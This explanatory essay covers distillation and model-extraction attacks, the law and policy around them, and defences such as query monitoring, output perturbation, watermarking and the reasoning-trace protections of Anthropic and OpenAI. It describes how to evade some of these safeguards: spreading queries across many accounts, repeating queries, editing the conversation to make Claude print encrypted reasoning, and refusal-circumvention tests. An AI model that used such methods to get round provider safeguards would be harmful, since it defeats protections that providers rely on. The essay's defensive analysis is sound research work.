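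Experiments have found that training on another model's answers can make a model more cautious or less. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the models they had started from, so some of ChatGPT's caution had transferred along with its style. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite effect. Models that already had safeguards became more willing to answer harmful requests after they were trained on harmless instruction data, including Alpaca's. Alpaca's answers had come from an OpenAI model, so training on them was a form of distillation.

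Training on reasoning traces seems to have a similar effect. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that models trained on R1's traces were less safe than the original models. R1 was itself less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini in the same tests, so its students may have inherited this weakness. The result doesn't show what happens when the teacher is well protected.

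In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, with a common technique for getting around refusals. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This doesn't show that distillation caused the difference. DeepSeek may have invested less in safety training, which it could have added to a distilled model as easily as to any other.

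A copy starts without the provider's external filters, and training on another model's answers can make a model refuse less than it did before. How well protected the finished model is depends on the safeguards its developer adds. Publishing the weights adds a further risk, because anyone can then retrain the model to refuse less, whether or not it began as a copy.

These dangers come from what other people might do with a copy, and they hardly affect the customers of the original service. Google said in a February statement, quoted by The Hacker News, that the risk is "concentrated among model developers and service providers".

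### The charge against the accusers

Many commentators have pointed out that the accusers also trained their models on other people's work. Computer Weekly lists some of the resulting disputes. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and music publishers are suing it for another $3 billion. OpenAI faces a group of 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how DeepSeek's conduct differed from their own, but none had replied by publication.

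They could have mentioned that the alleged campaigns involved false accounts and broke terms that customers had accepted, whereas an author whose book a company copies has usually agreed to nothing. A court might treat the campaigns as a matter of contract or fraud and the book copying as a matter of copyright. But these differences don't weaken the authors' complaint. Anthropic has also argued that training is lawful "fair use" because it turns books into something new, and a distiller could say much the same about chatbot answers.

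American companies have also benefited from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on an open Chinese model. These cases may not have broken any rules, since Chinese developers often publish their models openly.

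### Law and government

The Hacker News described distillation by competitors as illegal, while Reuters reported that distillation is not illegal. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains why there is no simple answer under American law.

- **Copyright** requires a human author, so it doesn't protect the text that a model generates. The Supreme Court let that rule stand in March 2026.
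- **Trade secret law** protects secrets, and a public API gives its answers to any customer. There is a possible opening in a case about a company that scraped 43 million insurance quotes from a rival's public website. A federal appeals court held that collecting them on that scale was improper, although anyone could look up a single quote. No court has yet extended this to model answers that a provider sells with permission.
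- **Contract** gives the provider a claim against a customer who breaks its terms, but not against someone who buys the answers from that customer.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** prohibits unauthorised access to computers, which is difficult to allege against a paying customer.

Tiwari's hardest case is a competitor who has valid accounts and respects every usage limit. The campaigns that Anthropic describes involved fraudulent accounts, so a claim based on contract or access might be stronger there, if Anthropic could bring the people responsible to court.

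The Trump administration began with warnings. In his memo, Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, develop defensive practices with them and explore ways to punish foreign offenders. That same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, then consider sanctioning them or placing them on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what American companies may sell them.

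American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns. The advisory followed in September. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance against foreign distillation.

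Neither proposal seems to have become law by December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and put the Chinese labs on the Entity List. The measures that moved forward concerned chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package.

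Restricting chips could affect distillation too, though people disagree about how. Anthropic argues that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. Reuters describes distillation as a way around the controls, because a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard problem and reuse it many times. Both can be true, since a copier saves some computing but still has to train and run the student model. Lambert expects chip restrictions to have far more effect than attempts to block distillation, which he considers almost impossible to stop while companies sell access to their best models.

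China's government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for the country's factories. A policy package from January 2026 supports the technique but does not tell companies to copy American models. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

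## Detecting, hindering and proving extraction

An owner can monitor queries for signs of extraction, make the answers less useful for training a copy, make querying more expensive, or collect evidence once a copy appears. Each defence also disadvantages honest customers in some way. Oliynyk and colleagues note that detection can't protect a model on its own, because the owner only learns that someone is copying the model or already has. They add that attackers can evade many of the published defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

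### Watching the queries

The best-known detector comes from *PRADA* (2019), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues. For each new query, PRADA finds the same client's nearest earlier query with the same label and records the distance between them. Ordinary pictures vary in many ways, so these distances roughly follow a bell curve.

When an attacker makes queries by altering earlier ones, the distances between them don't follow a bell curve. For example, if Jacobian-based augmentation is used on handwritten digits of 784 pixels with a step of 0.1, each new picture lies at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the one it came from, so many of the distances bunch at or just below 2.8. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores how closely a set of numbers follows a bell curve, and raises an alarm when the score is too low. It caught every earlier extraction attack its inventors tried, with no false alarms.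 Most honest customers would never notice it, although the distances between consecutive frames of a video might also be suspiciously regular.

PRADA keeps a separate history for each client, which makes it weak against an attacker with many accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests. An attack of 100,000 queries spread evenly over 20,000 accounts would leave about five per account, too few to show whether the distances between them follow a bell curve. An altered picture and its original may also arrive from different accounts, so neither account's history would contain the telltale short distance between the two.

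Attacks that use natural photographs are also hard to detect by measuring distances between queries, because those distances look like the ones between ordinary queries. Atli and colleagues trained a separate detector to tell Knockoff Nets' photographs from a service's usual inputs, but concluded that a more realistic attacker could still evade the known defences.

### Queries that no detector can recognise

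*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that analyse queries to decide which clients to block. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops every client who would otherwise reconstruct the model. Assuming that a certain computational problem is hard, Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute.

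The puzzle is called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly picks a few positions in a string of bits, then publishes many random strings, each labeled with whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. Some of the labels are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the positions if every label were right, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

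The attacker uses the puzzle to hide its queries, which are built from such strings and look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret positions. The attacker does know them, so it can combine the answers into a description of the tree. A detector that could tell these queries from honest ones could also be used to make progress on the puzzle.

The theorem rules out a general proof that watching queries is enough to protect a model, but it has limits. It shows that a successful attack exists for some models, but gives little indication of how many queries an attack on an image classifier would take. The disguised queries imitate honest inputs whose features vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. The theorem also doesn't apply to owners who change the answers, charge for them or check who their customers are.

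### Distorting the probabilities

An owner can also return less informative answers, most simply by rounding the probabilities. If the API rounds the earlier photograph's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gap between the cat and dog logits appears to be 1.25 instead of 1. This prevents an attacker from solving for exact weights, but a surrogate can still learn from the rounded values. Returning only labels hinders the attacker more, and lowered the accuracy of *CaBaGe*'s CIFAR-100 surrogates by about 11.5 points. But honest customers also lose the confidence values that could help them decide which answers to check.

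Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) proposed a more aggressive method in *Prediction Poisoning*. The owner changes the probabilities so that training on them pushes the surrogate in a wrong direction. If y is the true answer, ỹ the altered one and g the gradient that each would produce in the surrogate, the owner chooses

ỹ to maximise the angle between g(ỹ) and g(y), with ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε controls how much distortion honest customers have to accept. The owner can't see the surrogate's weights, so it computes the gradients on a stand-in network of its own.

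Suppose the surrogate's probabilities for the photograph are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the slopes of the surrogate's loss with respect to its three logits.

| Answer returned | Cat | Dog | Truck | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.165 | 0.055 | 0.110 | Raises cat, lowers dog and truck |
| Altered: 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | Lowers cat, raises dog |

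The angle between the two rows of slopes is about 139°, so the altered answer makes the surrogate worse. The predicted label is still "cat", so a customer who needs only the label is unaffected.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz report that the defence multiplied attackers' error rates by up to 85. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, an 85-fold increase is possible only where the undefended copy was wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The figure is therefore little evidence of how well the defence works on harder tasks.

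The main weakness of this defence is that, if the owner always preserves the top label, the attacker can ignore the distorted probabilities and train on that label alone. Earlier experiments showed that 45,000 hard labels for related photographs can be enough for about 90% fidelity on CIFAR-10. A defence that preserves labels can therefore reduce a soft-label attack only to the level of a hard-label one. To do more, the owner has to return some wrong labels, which honest customers also receive. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, make the same criticism of defences that only perturb probabilities.

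If every true answer has its own altered version, an attacker who works out the rule can also reverse the distortion. *ModelGuard* (2024), by Tang, Dai and colleagues, therefore limits how much information the altered answer contains about the true one. The principle resembles rounding. If answers of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and answers of 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09 both come back as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacker can't tell which one the model computed. In the paper's experiments, ModelGuard protected models against adaptive attackers better than earlier defences did, and it distorted customers' answers less. It still can't hide a label that the customer is supposed to receive.

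### Misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs

Since wrong labels harm honest customers, an owner would like to send them only to attackers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) tried this in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. They observed that attackers mostly send out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the target trained on. The owner trains a second network to give wrong answers, then mixes the two:

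answer = (1 − α) · (target's answer) + α · (misleading answer)

The weight α is close to 0 when the target is confident about an input and close to 1 when it isn't, so a clear photograph of a cat gets the true answer and a meaningless generated pattern gets a misleading one. The defence reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest customers by less than 0.5%.

Gurve and colleagues aimed MisGUIDE at attacks such as DFME and DisGUIDE, whose generators start from random noise and produce many out-of-distribution pictures. It handles each query as follows:

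1. A vision transformer, pretrained separately from the target, turns the picture into a list of features, and a detector uses these to judge whether the picture resembles the training data.
2. If it does, the customer gets the target's answer.
3. If it doesn't, the program draws a random number and compares it with a threshold that the owner has set. The result decides whether the answer is correct or deliberately wrong.

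MisGUIDE can return wrong labels, so it also works on a service that returns only labels. Its random step gives an honest customer with an unusual picture some chance of a correct answer, whereas adaptive misinformation distorts the answer to every picture its detector rejects. Gurve and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MisGUIDE balanced keeping the service accurate against making copies inaccurate better than earlier defences did.

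Both methods depend on attackers sending unfamiliar inputs. Gurve and colleagues define the attacker's queries as out-of-distribution and honest ones as in-distribution. This distinction can blur when the attacker sends real photographs. A surrogate trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier's answers to CIFAR-100 pictures can come within two percentage points of the classifier's accuracy, and a detector strict enough to reject those pictures would probably reject many honest queries too.

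Deliberately wrong answers also harm customers who may be least able to cope with them. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, may send a classifier images unlike those it was trained on. A wrong answer is then worse than a refusal, because nobody knows to ignore it.

### Asking the same question again

Random answers have a further weakness, which Moshruba and Parsa measured on spiking neural networks. These networks pass signals as short pulses. The ones in the study converted each pixel into pulses at random, so the same picture could get different labels on different queries. Moshruba and Parsa tested whether this randomness made the networks harder to copy than ordinary ones.

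Surrogates agreed with spiking networks on random inputs 38% less often than surrogates of ordinary networks agreed with their targets, but this gap shrank to 8% after Moshruba and Parsa allowed for the spiking networks' inconsistency. A network that can give different labels for the same input can't agree perfectly with any surrogate, and on random inputs in the format used for MNIST, the spiking network gave its own most common label only 63.6% of the time. Adversarial examples meant to produce a particular wrong label also transferred to the spiking networks 54% less often than to ordinary ones.

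They then tested an attacker who asked each question five times and kept the commonest label. Suppose a service gives the right label with probability 0.7 and a wrong one otherwise. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Querying each picture five times therefore removes almost half of the errors, but it meant that the attacker could label only 20,480 different pictures with a fixed budget of 102,400 queries. On MNIST, the repeated queries restored the transfer of targeted adversarial examples to the level seen with an ordinary network, although a 6% gap in agreement on test pictures remained.

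The same trick would weaken MisGUIDE if it drew a new random number each time a query was repeated. An owner can prevent that by always giving the same answer to the same input, but then a customer who receives a wrong answer cannot discover the error by asking again. Randomness also reduced accuracy for all customers. On CIFAR-10, the spiking network was 72.56% accurate, compared with 80.21% for the ordinary one.

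Adding the noise during training avoids changing the answers afterwards. Differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any single training record, works this way. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, conclude that differential privacy also forces an attacker to collect more data to make an equally good copy. But on one set of sensor readings, it lowered accuracy by up to 35% for AlexNet and by under 18% for LeNet, a smaller network. Encrypting the computation hides the weights and inputs but still delivers an answer, so Trieu and colleagues say that encrypted services need separate controls on their outputs to resist extraction.

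### Raising the price of a query

An owner can also return correct answers but require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues use a puzzle in which the computer must find a number that makes the output of a scrambling function start with a given number of zeros. The only way to find one is to try one number after another. Each extra binary zero doubles the expected number of attempts, which is about 1,000 for ten zeros and 131,000 for seventeen.

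The service sets the difficulty of each query's puzzle according to how much the query reveals about the model, using a measure from differential privacy. Customers who send typical inputs get easy puzzles, while someone whose queries extract a lot of information gets hard ones. Dziedzic and colleagues report that this multiplied an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 and a regular customer's by at most two.

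A hundredfold increase in the time per query may not stop an attacker. If a query normally takes a tenth of a second, 100,000 queries take just under three hours. With the defence, they would take about twelve days on one processor, or about three hours on a hundred. That might discourage a student, but probably not a company that trains large models. An attacker whose inputs resemble ordinary traffic would also get easier puzzles. The extra work is probably most effective against data-free attacks, which need millions of informative queries.

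### Evidence in the copy

If prevention fails, the owner may want to prove that a rival's model is a copy. An ordinary watermark is a set of odd inputs for which the owner has trained the target to give odd answers. It tends not to survive extraction, because an attacker who sends normal inputs never sees the odd answers, so the surrogate doesn't learn them.

*DAWN* (2021), by Szyller, Atli and colleagues, puts the watermark in the API's answers. The API returns a wrong label for under 0.5% of each client's queries, and the owner records those queries and their labels. A secret key determines which inputs get wrong labels, so repeating a query gives the same answer. A surrogate trained on the answers memorises some of the wrong labels, and the owner can later check a suspect model for them.

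The check is a statistical test. Suppose the owner sends a ten-class suspect model 20 of the recorded inputs, and the model gives the recorded wrong label for 12 of them. The owner assumes that an independent model would pick each recorded label with a probability of at most 0.1. Such a model would match about two of the 20, and the chance of 12 or more matches is

C(20,12) × 0.1¹² × 0.9⁸ + … + 0.1²⁰ ≈ 0.00000006

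Here C(20,12) is the number of ways to choose which 12 inputs match, and the later terms cover 13 to 20 matches. The result is about one in 17 million, so coincidence is a very poor explanation.

A lower threshold would be risky. An innocent model gets seven or more matches with a probability of about 0.0024, so an owner who tested 1,000 innocent models would expect to accuse two or three of them.

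The calculation also depends on the probability of 0.1. If the recorded labels are plausible, such as "dog" for a blurred cat, an independent model might choose each with a probability of 0.5. It would then reach 12 matches about a quarter of the time, so the same result would be very weak evidence of extraction.

Szyller, Atli and colleagues report that DAWN watermarked every surrogate in their tests, let owners claim their models with confidence above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, and reduced accuracy by 0.03% to 0.5%. The owner has to test the suspect on exactly the inputs that the client sent, because surrogates repeat few of a target's isolated mistakes on new inputs, as Oliynyk and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. An attacker whose training method discards labels that look inconsistent with similar examples might therefore remove much of the watermark. The owner also needs access to the suspect model, which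 a thief who uses it privately won't provide.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense Against Model Extraction* (2021), by Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, describes a watermark that does not require giving customers wrong answers. The owner trains the target to use the same internal features for watermark inputs as for ordinary ones, so a surrogate that learns the task from ordinary queries also learns the watermark. In the paper's tests, the owner could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to the copy, and the target lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. A confidence of 95% would be weak grounds for an accusation, since the test would wrongly flag one in twenty models that were not copies.

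### Evidence without a watermark, and false claims

*Dataset Inference* (2021), by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, needs no watermark, so an owner can use it on a model that is already in service. A network's training examples usually lie further from its decision boundaries than new examples do, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The owner measures how far training examples and unseen examples lie from the suspect model's boundaries, then tests whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. Maini and colleagues claimed ownership with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples.

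Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that dataset inference could wrongly identify an independent model as a copy if its training data came from the same source as the owner's, even when the two datasets didn't overlap. The method could also miss a real copy if the thief had used adversarial training, which moves the decision boundaries. The false accusation is the more troubling error, because competitors often collect similar data for the same task.

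Both methods so far assume that the owner is honest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues considered a dishonest accuser, who makes adversarial examples on their own model and registers them as a watermark. Such examples often transfer between models, so an unrelated model may also give the registered wrong labels, which the test would count as evidence of theft. They showed that most of the schemes they examined were vulnerable, and they produced false evidence against Amazon's image-recognition service.

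Here the accuser deliberately causes the earlier problem with the value of 0.1 by choosing inputs for which independent models are likely to agree on a wrong answer. Registering the inputs with a timestamp doesn't help, because the accuser can prepare them before the victim's model exists. A judge could check how the accuser made the inputs and test them on several independently trained models. The tests would give a realistic estimate of the probability of a coincidence, but someone would have to train those models.

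### Altering a language model's text

An owner of a language model can apply the same ideas to its text, so that customers can use the answers but a student model learns little from them. For example, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) varies the style of the reasoning traces. Students trained on them scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rewriting the traces with DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, didn't restore the students' accuracy. However, DIPPER dates from 2023 and is built on a much older language model, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* itself treats a modern language model as the more dangerous rewriter.

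According to *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers usually test a defence against a copier who trains equally on everything the API returns. A real copier could keep only the most useful examples or give them more weight. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence may work under some assumptions about the attacker and fail under others, so a test without stated assumptions can exaggerate the defence's value.

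*DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences only against naive copiers, so its results are an upper bound on how effective a defence is, not a lower bound as the paper describes them. The paper itself says that a better attacker could ask each question several times and combine the answers, or discard answers that fail a check, and would do at least as well as the naive one. A defence that fails the test is therefore useless, but one that passes may still fail in practice.

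*JudgeStealer* (2026) shows why the copier's goal matters too. Its attack copies a language model's ability to grade other models' answers. The paper tested the attack against a defence that retrains the target's last layer so that its probabilities differ as much as possible from a simulated student's, while its answers remain useful. With a small Qwen3 model, judging accuracy changed by 0.001 to 0.007, and the paper concludes that the defence had limited influence. A grade is a short answer, much like a hard label, so changing the probabilities behind it probably leaves the copier with nearly the same training data.

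### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

The companies that accused Chinese developers of copying have concentrated on hiding reasoning traces and closing accounts. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on where reasoning data can go, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for accounts that persist.

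Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the first of these. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from them. Distillers had found that editing the earlier conversation could make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and otherwise returns an error. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four older models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

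On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes it harder for a distiller to move harvested conversations to a new account after a ban. The classifier handles requests that try to get the reasoning in other ways. To find groups of accounts, Anthropic looks for signs that a single request wouldn't show, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of queries, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. PRADA doesn't pool information across accounts in this way. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours.

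Some of these measures also burden honest customers. Programs that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through may need rewriting. Developers can tell the API to drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and can use many more tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a false positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter would wrongly block 1,000 of every million honest requests. If only one request in 10,000 were an attempt at extraction, it would block about ten honest requests for every attempt it caught. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but an honest customer may have to pay for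 a wrongly blocked request.

Anthropic measured the reduction of 90% to 99% itself, and KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has confirmed it. The figure covers reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's platform and includes only the extraction that the company recognises. Suppose, for illustration, that distillers used to take 100 units of data, 90 of them by methods that Anthropic could detect. If the detectable part fell to one unit and the rest stayed at ten, Anthropic would measure a fall of about 99%, but the true fall would be 89%. If distillers had also moved 40 units to methods that it couldn't detect, the true fall would be 49%.

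The figure also leaves out ordinary answers, which remain useful for training. Researchers have reconstructed much of a hidden trace from visible text, and a student model in OpenAI's study learned from summaries. Nobody has published a comparison of copies made before and after the new measures, which would most directly test whether the measures make a difference. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences.

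OpenAI has since published a more demanding test, in which automated attackers adapted to the defence as they tried to make the model reveal protected reasoning from an earlier request. OpenAI says these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its first safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against the better protected GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, ANI reports. The results combine six attacking models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, so the strongest may have done better than the average.

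OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, added classifiers for inputs and outputs, and made the API discard reasoning if the preceding conversation has changed. It made these changes together, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Like Anthropic's, the figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

A very low success rate offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If 0.2% of attempts succeeded, half a million attempts would produce 1,000 traces, the number that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used to improve a Qwen model's mathematics. The account bans and usage limits therefore matter as much as the filter, because they determine how many attempts an attacker gets.

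A distiller can also respond to a defence by switching to another model. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing its GLM-5.3 model. CNN Chile reports that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to one from another laboratory when the safeguards made the answers less useful. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the account is right, the safeguards protected Claude Fable 5, but the copying continued on other models. OpenAI says it shares signs of such campaigns with other providers, and Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to take part, since distillers already divide their traffic among them.
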